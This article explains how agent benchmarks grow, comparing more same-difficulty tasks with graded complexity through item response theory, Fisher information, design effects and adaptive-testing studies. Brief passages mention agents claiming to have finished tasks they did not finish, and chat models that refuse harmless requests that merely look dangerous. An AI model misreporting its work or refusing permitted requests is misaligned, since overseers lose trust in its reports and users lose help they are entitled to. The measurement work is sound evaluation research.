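# Does varying task complexity reveal weaknesses in AI agents that adding more tasks of the same difficulty hides?

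## What are the two ways to make an agent benchmark bigger?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act in an environment, over several steps, to finish a task. It might run commands in a terminal, click through a company's web pages or edit a program's source code. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, each with an automatic check. Researchers run different agents on the tasks and compare how often they succeed.

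Agents outgrow these benchmarks. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real bug reports from popular Python projects, rose from 40% to above 80% in a year, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide Anthropic published in January 2026. Once agents pass nearly every task, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a good agent from a better one, and its maintainers have to decide what to add. They can add more tasks like the old ones, or they can design tasks that vary in length and structure. Several benchmark papers from 2026 argue in some form that adding similar tasks reveals little more about what an agent can do, while tasks of varied complexity expose weaknesses that otherwise stay hidden.

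### The parts of a task

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from office work. The agent plays an IT worker at a company that runs on ServiceNow, a web platform that large firms use for internal requests and records. It receives a ticket to restock whatever is running low. The agent has to open a dashboard, read off every item whose stock is below a threshold, order enough of each from a catalogue to reach the minimum, and close the ticket.

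The ticket is the instruction. The copy of ServiceNow, with its records in a known starting state, is the environment. A programmer has also written a reference solution, a script that completes the whole job in the browser to prove that the task is possible. At the end a verifier, another small program, inspects the database and the open page and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Terminal tasks have the same four parts. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format in which the environment is a sealed software container, the reference solution is a shell script, and the agent sees only the instruction and the container.

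An agent's report that it completed a task doesn't prove that it did. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but Anthropic judges success by whether a reservation exists in the database.

The harness is the software that connects the model to the environment. It gives the model its tools, relays its actions and limits its time or turns. In the *WorkArena++* experiments, the harness showed the model a compressed text version of the current page and a history of its actions and thoughts, accepted one action at a time, and stopped the run after 50 steps. The same model might have scored differently with another harness. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) go further in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of about 1,500 papers, and conclude that the harness is often what limits how long a task an agent can finish.

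The success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent passes the task's check. Evaluators usually try each task several times because agents vary from run to run. An agent may pass one task in 90% of attempts and another in 50%, and averaging over tasks hides this difference. The research non-profit METR gives an example on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overall rate near 50% could equally have come from an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task.

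### WorkArena, and what came after it

Uniform expansion adds tasks to a benchmark that are about as difficult as the existing ones and have a similar structure. Graded complexity means designing tasks at several levels that differ in length, in how the steps depend on one another, or in some other source of difficulty.

WorkArena is an early benchmark that its designers could have expanded in either way. Drouin and colleagues released it in 2024 with 33 tasks on the ServiceNow platform, most of them atomic, such as filling in a form with the listed values, sorting a list, or following a menu to a named page. Software can generate thousands of versions of each task, but *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that the versions vary along a single axis, such as a different form or a different question. Generating ten thousand form-filling tasks would have made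 WorkArena bigger with little effort.

Boisvert and colleagues chained atomic tasks into workflows instead. To onboard a new employee, for example, the agent must find the right page, create a user account, open the service catalogue, order a laptop and assign the laptop to the new user. They built 341 workflows and presented each in two ways, which makes 682 tasks. The original atomic tasks became level L1. At L2, the agent receives the steps in the chat. At L3, it finds only a ticket with the key details and has to look up the procedure in the company's knowledge base if it needs one.

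GPT-4o, the best model tested, passed 42.7% of attempts at L1, 3.0% at L2 and none at L3. Fifteen people, most of whom had barely seen ServiceNow before and had half an hour to learn it, passed 93.9% of a sample of L2 and L3 tasks.

The gap between people and agents is striking, but the drop from level to level is harder to read. Suppose GPT-4o had to pass four atomic tasks in a row, each with a 42.7% chance and independently of the others. It would finish 0.427⁴ of the time, which is 3.3%. This is only a rough comparison, since the workflows differ in length and some of their links are not L1 tasks, but it is uncomfortably close to the 3.0% that GPT-4o actually scored. The new levels were also poor at ranking the models of the day. GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3 had scored 6.1%, 12.4% and 17.9% at L1, a clear order, and all three scored zero at L2. Statisticians call this a floor effect: information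 disappears because nearly everyone fails. (A ceiling effect is the same loss when nearly everyone passes.)

L2 became more useful as agents improved. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 could not be distinguished by their L2 scores, but models' scores now vary widely. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (April 2026) reports 40.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 185 L2 tasks, against 9.7% for a small model trained on examples of web tasks and 2.2% for the same model before that training.

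Recent designs often vary complexity in a more controlled way. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair visual software, changes one demand of a working task while keeping the application and the underlying repair the same. The designers might make the shapes in a selection problem more intricate, or require that one more kind of user interaction still work after the fix. They look for the point at which an agent's performance changes as that demand grows, and don't give the family of tasks an overall difficulty score.

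"More tasks of the same difficulty" is also an imprecise phrase, because equally hard tasks can be quite different from each other. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) treats coverage and difficulty as separate qualities of a benchmark. Good coverage means that tasks require structurally different sequences of tool use, rather than many near-duplicates. A benchmark could gain coverage without getting any harder, and that would not be uniform expansion in the strict sense. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) points out that a benchmark full of small code fixes in a single place under-represents tasks that require changes in several places, and that the overall success rate would not show this.

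### What "harder" and "longer" run together

From here on, difficulty means how often agents fail a task. It has to be measured, and it depends on which agents attempt the task and what they have to work with. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Benchmarking the Residual* that the same restructuring of a program may be easy when a failing test points to the problem and hard when feedback arrives only at the end. Complexity means the features of a task that a designer can see beforehand, such as the number of steps, the dependencies between them, and the distractors. Designers expect complexity to make a task difficult, but it doesn't always.

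Length is harder to measure. A task's horizon is the minimum number of effective steps it requires. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 at eight actions, however many a given agent takes. An agent that spends 50 actions on a simple job because it keeps failing at one part has not performed a long task. A count of actions can also understate how much an agent has done, since one shell command may alter hundreds of files. Even the horizon combines two things that Huang and colleagues separate: work, the number of operations a task needs, and depth, the number of turns that must come in sequence because each depends on reading the previous output.

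Human completion time is another measure of length. METR uses it to define an agent's time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete at a given rate, usually half the time. Everyone understands this measure, but it doesn't measure how long the agent runs, and it follows difficulty for AI only loosely. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

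Chen and colleagues distinguish a task's horizon from a model's context length, which is how much text the model can attend to at once. A model with a short context can get through a long task if its harness summarises as it goes. Adding more text or data also doesn't make a task harder by itself. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on training agents for complex work, notes that extra files and pages change little in a search task if the path to the right source stays obvious.

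METR describes solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as "a 1-hour task done 1000 times", rather than a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could each take one problem, or a program could send a thousand parallel requests to a model, without any loss. Searching ten million words of text for specific items can be divided in the same way. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

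By that standard, some tasks that look like graded complexity are uniform expansion combined into one task. Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps between existing ones, such as extra permission checks in an operating system. Breadth extension joins independent tasks into a single workflow, which is closer to METR's row of mathematics problems, though it adds some coordination. For example, a robot that stacks cubes and then starts another job may have to check that it has not knocked over the stack.

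### The claim, split in two

The case for varying complexity contains a statistical claim and a diagnostic one, and evidence for either may leave the other untouched.

Supporters of varying task complexity argue on statistical grounds that more tasks of the same difficulty add little information about an agent's ability. If an agent passes nearly every form-filling task, an evaluator can guess the next result before running it, so that result barely changes the estimate. A thousand more forms would measure the agent's success rate on forms more precisely but wouldn't show whether it can onboard an employee. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) shows the kind of pattern supporters have in mind, in a comparison of web agents on finding a target item. The agents did about equally well when they could find the item by glancing at the list. Larger models began to outperform smaller ones when the task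 needed filters or a search. The two strongest models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, clearly outperformed the third, Qwen3.5, only when agents had to open the pages of individual items.

A ranking does not explain why agents fail, however. The diagnostic claim is that graded tasks expose failures that easy tasks never trigger. For example, an agent cannot lose track of an early instruction in a task that ends after one step. How evaluators group the tasks also matters for diagnosis. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistant agents, warns that two cases labeled "email" may place quite different structural demands on the agent, so a score for email hides what went wrong.

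*WorkArena++* shows that a benchmark can reveal agents' weaknesses without ranking models well. Its upper levels did almost nothing to rank models in 2024, but Boisvert and colleagues still learned a good deal from reading the records of failed runs. Agents invented buttons that would have finished the job in one click, and they repeated actions that had no effect on the page. It is less clear that only complex tasks could have revealed these failures, since a model can also invent a button on a simple form, and the published error analysis does not compare simple and complex tasks.

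There are three main objections. First, longer tasks give ordinary errors more chances to occur, so success falls with length even if no step gets harder and the agent has no weakness that short tasks would miss. Second, difficulty levels and labels are often wrong. Huang and colleagues found that the difficulty labels language models assign while generating terminal tasks barely correlate with how often models pass those tasks. Third, an evaluator sometimes needs more tasks of the same kind. METR, for example, says that measuring the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

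## How much does one more task of the same difficulty tell us?

Arithmetic can settle much of the statistical claim, given a model of how an agent's ability determines its chance of passing a task. Item response theory, which was developed for testing people, provides such a model. *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) names the GRE and the TOEFL among the exams that use such methods to choose questions. The theory places test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties on one scale, so an evaluator can say how far an agent's ability is above or below a task's difficulty.

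### From ability to success rate

The simplest version has one parameter per task. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, write the probability p that a model with ability θ passes an item of difficulty b as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where the constant a is the same for every item. With a = 1, ability and difficulty are in logits, which are natural logarithms of odds. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes half the time. One logit higher it passes 73% of the time, and three logits higher 95%.

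Balkır and colleagues estimate a task's difficulty from earlier models' average score on it. If those models pass a task 80% of the time, its difficulty is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, on a scale where the average model has ability zero.

The two-parameter version gives each task its own a, called its discrimination. On a highly discriminating task, the chance of success rises steeply as ability passes the task's difficulty. On a task with low discrimination, strong and weak agents do about equally well, which can be a sign of a flawed task. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many low-discrimination questions in standard benchmarks had wrong answer labels. Tasks of equal difficulty can differ greatly in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model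 to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark.

For agents, θ describes a model and its harness together. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits θ into a part for each, and the resulting statistical model performs about as well on coding benchmarks as the ordinary one with a single θ.

### What one result is worth

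Fisher information measures how much one task's result narrows the estimate of an agent's ability. Let y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of the ability θ, given that result, is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression in θ shows how hard the result pulls the estimate up or down. In the item response model the slope simplifies to a(y − p), which is the surprise in the result multiplied by the discrimination. A pass that everyone expected has a slope near zero. Fisher information is the variance of the slope, and since y has variance p(1 − p), one task contributes

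I = a²p(1 − p)

The information from independent tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(sum of information). A task is most informative when p is 50%, where it contributes a²/4. Its contribution goes to zero as success approaches either 0% (the floor effect) or 100% (the ceiling effect). With a = 1, the decline looks like this:

| Ability minus difficulty | Success rate | Information per task | Tasks needed to match one at 50% |
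|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 38 |

The same numbers hold when the agent's ability is below the task's difficulty, with passes and failures swapped, so WorkArena's L2 tasks in 2024 were as uninformative about GPT-3.5 as very easy forms would be about a current agent. Information falls slowly around the middle of the range, though, and drops to half its maximum only at success rates of about 15% and 85% (Ndzomga, 2026, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*).

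This is consistent with ordinary error bars, which measure uncertainty in the success rate, not in the agent's ability. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a success rate p over n tasks as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is smallest near 0% and 100%. A score of 98% is therefore more precise than a score of 50% on the same number of tasks, but it changes little when ability does. An improvement of one logit lifts an agent from 50% to 73%, but lifts a 95% agent by only 3 points. Close to the ceiling, the score's sensitivity to ability shrinks faster than its standard error, so it measures ability less precisely.

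Some real benchmarks consist mostly of such items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, the vast majority of questions carry little information about a model of median ability, and a small number of highly discriminating questions provide most of the information. On SimpleSafety, the information is spread more evenly across questions. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), the share of nearly uninformative items is largest for the weakest and strongest models. Part of that result comes from treating each item's estimated difficulty as exact, and averaging over the uncertainty in the estimates avoids much of the loss of information.

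### Two agents and a hundred tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally difficult tasks with a = 1, and two agents have abilities 3 and 4 logits above that difficulty. The agents would score about 95.3% and 98.2% on average, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.3 points. The difference of 2.9 points has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = 2.5 points, so it is roughly 1.2 standard errors. The weaker agent would tie with or beat the stronger one in about one run in six.

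If these are replaced with 100 tasks midway between the two agents, half a logit above the weaker and half a logit below the stronger, the expected scores are about 38% and 62%. Each score is less precise than before, which raises the standard error of the difference to 6.9 points. But the gap grows to 24.5 points, roughly 3.6 standard errors, so the weaker agent would almost never score higher.

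To distinguish the two agents as well as 100 midway tasks do, an evaluator would need about 930 easy ones. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so the evaluator needs (3.57/1.17)², or about 9.3, times as many. Working on the ability scale gives the same answer. The two agents are one logit apart, and the standard error of that difference is 0.89 logits with 100 easy tasks and 0.29 with 100 midway ones. Balkır and colleagues convert such figures into a probability that one model is really better than another. If both ability estimates equalled the true abilities, their formula would give 87% for the easy tasks and 99.97% for the midway ones.

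Running this many agent tasks is expensive. Ndzomga collected costs from a public leaderboard, where the median cost of one attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task is $3.26, rising to as much as $32 for the most expensive agent. At the median price, running both agents on 930 tasks would cost about $6,100, compared with $650 for 100 tasks. Someone also has to write and check the additional 830 tasks.

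The example assumes, among other things, that the harder tasks discriminate as well as the easy ones. If the harder tasks had unreliable checks and their a fell to 0.5, each would carry about a quarter of the information, and about 240 easy tasks would match them. The error bars near the ceiling are also rough. The usual 95% interval for the stronger agent runs from 95.6% to an impossible 100.8%. Such problems are behind the advice in the title of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025). The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies these intervals.

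Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that every task gives an agent exactly the same chance of success. If that were true, we would learn no more from a new task than from a second attempt at an old one. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions, which is zero in the example, and a part from the randomness of each answer. Retrying the same questions shrinks only the second part. METR's results for GPT-5 show that the chance of success varies more than this across real tasks, so a new task can reveal something beyond what retries would.

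Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, which reduces the noise if both models tend to do worse on the same questions. This would not help here, because the 100 tasks are all equally hard.

### The cost of similar tasks

The calculation so far assumes that results are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. Tasks that software generates from one template often break this assumption. If an agent misreads a date field on one version of a form, it will probably misread it on the other versions, so the evaluator learns little more from ten failures than from one.

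Leslie Kish worked out the correction in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. Suppose n tasks come in families of m, and let ρ be the share of the total variance in results that lies between families. The variance of the average score then grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect, and the n tasks are worth only

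n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 200 tasks in families of ten with ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so they are worth about 36.

Adding tasks to existing families barely helps. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with people's ratings of model outputs, derives that a correlated group can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent observations. With ρ = 0.5, the limit is two. A family of ten is already worth 1.8 independent observations, so doubling the size of every family, for 400 tasks in all, raises the total from 36 to 38. Writing 20 new families of ten instead, also for 400 tasks, raises it to 73, even if the new families are exactly as difficult as the old ones.

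Miller's measurements on question-answering benchmarks suggest that ρ varies widely, so 0.5 may not suit every benchmark. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so its families also have ten members. Allowing for the families made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28 and makes the 2,500 questions equivalent to about 700 independent ones. The same adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, but raised it by only a tenth on the reading test RACE-H.

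In a more extreme case, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated the 5,180 multiple-choice questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, a benchmark on industrial maintenance, from 118 rules written by experts. They report a correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule and a design effect of about 40, which reduces the effective sample to about 130 questions.

That figure is probably too low. With such a high correlation, a model would get nearly all of a rule's questions right or nearly all of them wrong, yet only 7.3% of rule-model pairs score exactly 0% or 100%. De Silva and colleagues also computed confidence intervals with the rule as the unit, and these are 3.2 times as wide as the naive ones. That corresponds to a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample of about 500, which is still only a tenth of the number of questions. A test of the difference between the two best models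 gives a p-value of 0.15 when it treats all the questions as independent, but 0.51 when it is run across rules.

### Where the argument stops

Under the information formula, a task adds less information the further its difficulty is from the agent's ability, whether or not other tasks share that difficulty. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on each task, the thousandth independent task adds as much information as the first, although the standard error falls by less each time. For one agent of known ability, the most informative set has every task at that ability. A hundred tasks spread evenly from three logits below the agent's ability to three above would give only as much information as about 60 tasks at that ability.

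A single difficulty level often works for comparing agents too. When two agents are less than about 2.6 logits apart, tasks midway in difficulty between their ability levels are the most informative. At 2.6 logits apart, the weaker agent would pass 21% of those tasks and the stronger agent 79%. Splitting the tasks between an easier and a harder level reduces the error only when the gap is larger than that.

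Agents at the frontier are often closer in ability than this. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven recent agents 250 tasks that required finding and repairing planted security flaws in open-source software, then fitted the one-parameter model to the results. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts 77% success for the four leading agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. The top group is only about 1.5 logits above the bottom group. If the only aim were to rank these eleven agents on one ability, the best design would give every task the same difficulty, a little above the current median.

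That design would not stay the best for long. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to above 80% in a year, which multiplied the odds of success at least sixfold. If all its tasks were equally hard, each would have lost a third of its information in that time. Another sixfold rise in the odds would take agents to 96% and leave each task with about a sixth of its original information. In a training run that Hofmann and colleagues simulated, the most informative questions similarly shifted from very easy to very hard as the model improved.

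CWE-bench can still measure some improvement, since 66 of its 250 tasks have an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability. But there are 20 tasks that no agent solved. Hofmann and colleagues warn that an item response model cannot rank such tasks by difficulty, because every agent fails both a task just out of reach and a nearly impossible one. An evaluator can add hard tasks in advance but won't know how far apart they are in difficulty until some agent starts solving them.

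Tasks at a single difficulty level also cannot show how quickly success falls as tasks get harder, because a steep success curve and a shallow one can pass through the same point. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015), a review of experimental design, gives the standard solution for estimating the position and slope of a logistic curve together, which is to run half the trials where the success rate is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%. Each trial then provides less information about the curve's position but more about its slope.

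Choosing those two levels requires a guess at the slope, and a guess that spreads tasks too widely can waste far more of them than one that puts them too close together. In an example from Atkinson and Woods, levels that suit a slope of 0.5 are only 5.7% efficient if the true slope is 2, because almost every trial ends in a predictable success or failure. An experimenter would need more than 17 times as many trials as with the best levels. The opposite mistake, placing the levels too close together, leaves an efficiency of 42%.

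When the evaluator knows less beforehand, the best design may need more levels. Braess and Dette proved this for a broad class of curves in *On the number of support points of maximin and Bayesian optimal designs* (2007). For example, for an exponential curve with an unknown rate, the best design needs two levels if the rate lies between 1 and 10, and six if it lies between 1 and 200. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) finds a smaller effect for logistic curves. With fairly good prior knowledge, the two-level design keeps more than 99.99% of its efficiency. With vague prior knowledge, the best design has a third level.

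A third level can also help show whether a logistic curve is the wrong model. Two levels cannot, because a logistic curve can pass exactly through any two success rates strictly between 0% and 100%. Atkinson and Woods make this point about minimal designs in general. If an agent's success declines smoothly up to a certain task length and then collapses, detecting the collapse requires enough levels to show the bend. The design that estimates an assumed curve most precisely may not include enough levels to do this.

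All of these designs concern a single ability, and a single score cannot show what kind of weakness an agent has. The top four agents on CWE-bench score between 64.2% and 67.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 33 flaws at least once that GPT-6 Astra missed in all four attempts, and GPT-6 Astra repaired 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 always missed. The order of the top four also changes across the ten classes of software weakness, with GPT-6 Astra best at problems with cryptography and secrets, for example. Chance must account for some of this variation, since each class has only 17 to 40 tasks. The benchmark also counts an attempt as a failure if a safety filter blocks the request, so two agents could have the same score when one lacks a skill and the other was blocked from using it.

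Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have stronger evidence from chat models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in ability across their eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Averaging the two kinds of test would hide this trade-off, no matter how many questions they included or how well the difficulty suited the models.

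Zhuang and colleagues favour models that include several abilities, or a separate estimate for each skill. These models need tasks that call on different skills, which affects what the tasks must contain and only indirectly how hard they must be. The number of cases needed can also grow quickly. In their medical assistant example, covering every combination of up to three out of 20 diseases, five age groups and ten levels of difficulty would take 67,500 cases.

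## Do tests of real benchmarks confirm that well-placed tasks tell us more?

If the calculations above hold for real benchmarks, an evaluator should learn as much from a few tasks near an agent's ability as from many random ones. Researchers can check this with existing results by comparing how well a chosen subset of a benchmark's tasks and a random subset of the same size reproduce the result from the full benchmark. Because all the tasks come from existing benchmarks, these experiments can test the statistical claim but cannot show whether new, more complex tasks would expose new weaknesses. Much of the evidence also comes from static questions, which a model answers in a single response without tools.

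### Questions matched to the model

Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann and colleagues proposed in September 2025, works like an adaptive exam. They fitted two-parameter item response models to the results of 102 language models on six sets of static questions. The method gives a new language model the question with the highest Fisher information at the model's current estimated ability, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats until it reaches the question limit.

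Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six other models, using 61 to 94 checkpoints saved during each model's training. One baseline was accuracy on random questions. Another also used random questions but estimated ability with the item response model, so that they could separate the benefit of better scoring from the benefit of better questions.

The validity test used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 10 questions, the prediction was off by 20.0 places for random questions scored by accuracy, 14.1 for random questions scored by ability, and 10.1 for Fluid Benchmarking, which also selects the questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3. Better scoring reduced the error more than better questions did, and by 500 questions the choice of questions hardly mattered.

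Choosing the questions reduced noise much more than scoring by ability did. Hofmann and colleagues measured noise by adding up the size of each change in the score between successive stages of training, then dividing by the net change. With 100 questions, the result was 19.8 for accuracy on random questions, 17.8 for random questions scored by ability, and 6.1 for Fluid Benchmarking, which scores by ability and also chooses the questions.

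Fifty chosen questions even did better than accuracy on the full benchmarks, with a rank error of 8.8 against 9.1 and noise of 6.5 against 23.8. The noise figure for the full benchmarks is strange, because accuracy on 500 random questions had a noise of only 10.2, and more questions shouldn't make a score noisier. The noise measure becomes very large when a model's score ends close to where it began, which may have happened here.

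The chosen questions changed during training much as the theory predicts. For OLMo1-7B, an open model, the method picked very easy questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, at first and gradually harder ones later. For another model, OLMo2-7B, a ceiling on accuracy hid improvement. Over the last 30% of its training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability on 500 chosen questions kept rising.

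Harder questions alone did not have this effect. MAGI, a hard version of the general-knowledge test MMLU with 1,848 questions, gave a rank error of 14.5, compared with 8.3 for the same number of questions chosen by Fluid Benchmarking.

### Good questions or well-placed ones?

An adaptive test also favours questions with high discrimination, so its success doesn't prove that it works because it matches difficulty to ability. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in a set chosen by Fluid Benchmarking. Avoiding mislabelled questions would improve a test even if every question were equally hard.

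Balkır and colleagues provide a partial check. They extended adaptive testing to continuous scores, such as how closely a translation matches a reference. Their statistical model keeps the logistic curve for the expected score but replaces the pass-or-fail distribution with a normal one, whose variance is largest when the expected score is 0.5. They collected results from 21 language models on five datasets, covering nine combinations of dataset and metric. In each round, they calibrated the items on 17 models and ranked the other four, with a budget equivalent to about 20 items per model.

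Kendall's τ measures agreement with the full ranking as the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Adaptive testing averaged 0.75 and random selection 0.62. Ignoring ties, adaptive testing put about 88% of pairs in the right order using 2% of the items, compared with 81% for random selection. The 2% excludes running the calibration models on every item. With those runs included, adaptive testing reduces the total amount of testing only after about 70 further models.

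Balkır and colleagues also chose a fixed subset of items for discrimination alone, measured by how closely each item's scores followed the models' overall results. This subset averaged 0.71 and was the best method on four of the nine combinations, the same number as adaptive testing. Most of the advantage over random selection may therefore come from using items that discriminate well, with a smaller part from matching their difficulty to each model.

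The fixed subset did worse on unfamiliar models. When Balkır and colleagues calibrated on three model families and ranked three models from other families, its average τ fell to 0.63, compared with 0.76 for adaptive testing and 0.58 for random selection. On both metrics for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the fixed subset ranked the new models in roughly reverse order. Three models make only three pairs, so one swap changes τ by two thirds. I would therefore not read much into the exact averages.

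*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks of one-shot prompts and questions, with mixed results. It held out ten models at a time and compared rankings by Spearman's ρ, a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six prompts chosen by Fluid Benchmarking gave a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. With 38 prompts, the gap nearly disappeared (0.94 compared with 0.93). On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 17 random prompts did slightly better than 17 chosen ones.

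Results were most mixed on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. With 19 questions, adaptive selection scored about 0.71 and random selection 0.46. But random selection reached 0.90 with roughly 556 questions, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with 3,000. Spreading the questions over different difficulties helped. A method that picked a fixed subset to minimise the standard errors of the models' estimated abilities scored 0.68 with 68 questions, and 0.84 when it had to draw evenly from four bands of difficulty. The same requirement made little difference on most of the other benchmarks and lowered the score on some, including AIR-Bench with six prompts.

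The study also suggests that ability estimates can separate models whose scores are near the maximum. On a set of hostile dialogues from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The models may differ less than this range suggests, because ability estimates are least precise for scores near the maximum.

### When random selection does as well or better

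Careful selection of questions has less advantage over random selection as subsets grow. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measured the smallest difference in MMLU accuracy between two models that a subset could detect consistently. With 10 questions, it was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks, a method based on item response theory, and 20 points for random selection. With 500 questions, both could detect a difference of 2 points. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that a well-chosen random subset performs comparably to the strongest learned methods, even when results from hundreds or thousands of models are available for calibration.

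The results in *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (July 2026) count more strongly against the theory. The study covers 12 language models and 29,309 static questions from 11 benchmarks. It selected subsets of 50 to 1,000 questions by Fisher information, either treating each question's estimated difficulty as exact or averaging over its uncertainty. It then ranked the models on each subset, by both accuracy and re-estimated ability, and compared these rankings with the ranking from all the questions.

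Neither criterion reliably beat random selection. In 20 comparisons, informed selection did better only once, by 0.001. With 200 questions scored by accuracy, Kendall's τ was 0.53 when the study treated difficulty as exact and 0.77 when it averaged over the uncertainty, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for random questions.

The paper attributes this result to the reference ranking, which comes from the same fitted model as the question parameters. It argues that almost any reasonable subset of questions can recover such a ranking, and that an outside standard would be a harder test. Earlier work with the same kind of fitted model used human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on AI models' answers, but several of the 12 AI models are no longer on such leaderboards.

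This explains why random subsets did well, but not why the chosen ones did so much worse, since an easy target should have helped both. A more likely cause is that the criterion rates questions at a single reference ability, while the models' estimated abilities range from −7.4 to 6.8. Questions that suit a model in the middle of that range provide little information about models at either end. Averaging over uncertain difficulty makes the criterion less dependent on the reference ability, and it did recover much of the lost performance.

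The study also estimates a single ability for each model across all 11 benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues tried this with their six benchmarks and abandoned it. The model Amber-6.7B became less accurate on TruthfulQA during training, but its estimated ability rose because the fit gave more weight to questions that followed the general trend. A random subset also keeps roughly the original mix of benchmarks, while a subset chosen to be informative may not.

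The result is therefore a good reason not to use one set of "most informative" questions for models of very different ability. It is weaker evidence against matching questions to each model's ability, because the study did not test that. The reference ranking may also be unreliable, since the study could confidently order only 2 of the 66 pairs of models. However, such wide uncertainty is surprising with this many questions.

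### Choosing agent tasks

Agent benchmarks are smaller and each task costs more, so a good subset would save more money. Ndzomga tested a simple rule on eight of them, which was to keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks that had enough tasks in this range. Ndzomga then compared how held-out agents, including some with unfamiliar harnesses and some that arrived later, ranked on the remaining tasks and on the full benchmark.

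Averaged over all eight benchmarks, Spearman's ρ was 0.91 for the middle tasks, 0.88 for an even spread of difficulties, 0.82 for random tasks and 0.64 for the hardest tasks. The hardest tasks did badly because of the floor effect. The easiest tasks scored 0.89, but on half the benchmarks they were nearly the same set as the middle tasks.

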